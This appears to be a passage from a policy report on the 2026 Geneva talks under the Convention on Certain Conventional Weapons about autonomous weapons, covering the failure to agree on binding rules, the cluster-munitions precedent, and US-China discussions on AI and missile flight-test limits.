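The main international talks on military AI concern weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In 2026, countries disagreed over whether to negotiate binding rules, not over how many trials a country may hold.

Before the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed negotiating a draft treaty on autonomous weapons by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons in late October. Halfway through the conference, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States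 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The convention works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that an all-night session ended on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections. The parties settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" a text that may impose no legal obligations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the parties did not agree to negotiate binding rules. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

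Tefera and colleagues suggest that willing countries negotiate separately, as they did over cluster munitions from 2007. Those talks allowed voting and had a two-year deadline. The resulting treaty was signed by 111 countries, but not by the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty might make some autonomous weapons less acceptable, but a cap on missile flights would achieve little unless the countries that fly most of the missiles joined.

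The United States and China have also discussed AI directly, including when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Two years earlier, in Lima, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement concerns how the two governments use AI in war, so it would not slow the development of weapons even if both kept to it.

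The United States, Russia and China could agree on a flight-test quota without involving all 128 parties in Geneva, and could monitor it with equipment they already have. Lamberth and Scharre found that arms limits are easier to achieve when fewer countries have to take part. But the American government currently sees faster weapon development as an advantage. Williams, the head of NNSA, wrote in September that the United States was in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, and that being able to field new nuclear weapons quickly would discourage both from trying to get ahead with new weapons of their own. An administration that holds this view is unlikely to offer a quota unless it starts to believe that a rival can develop missiles faster.
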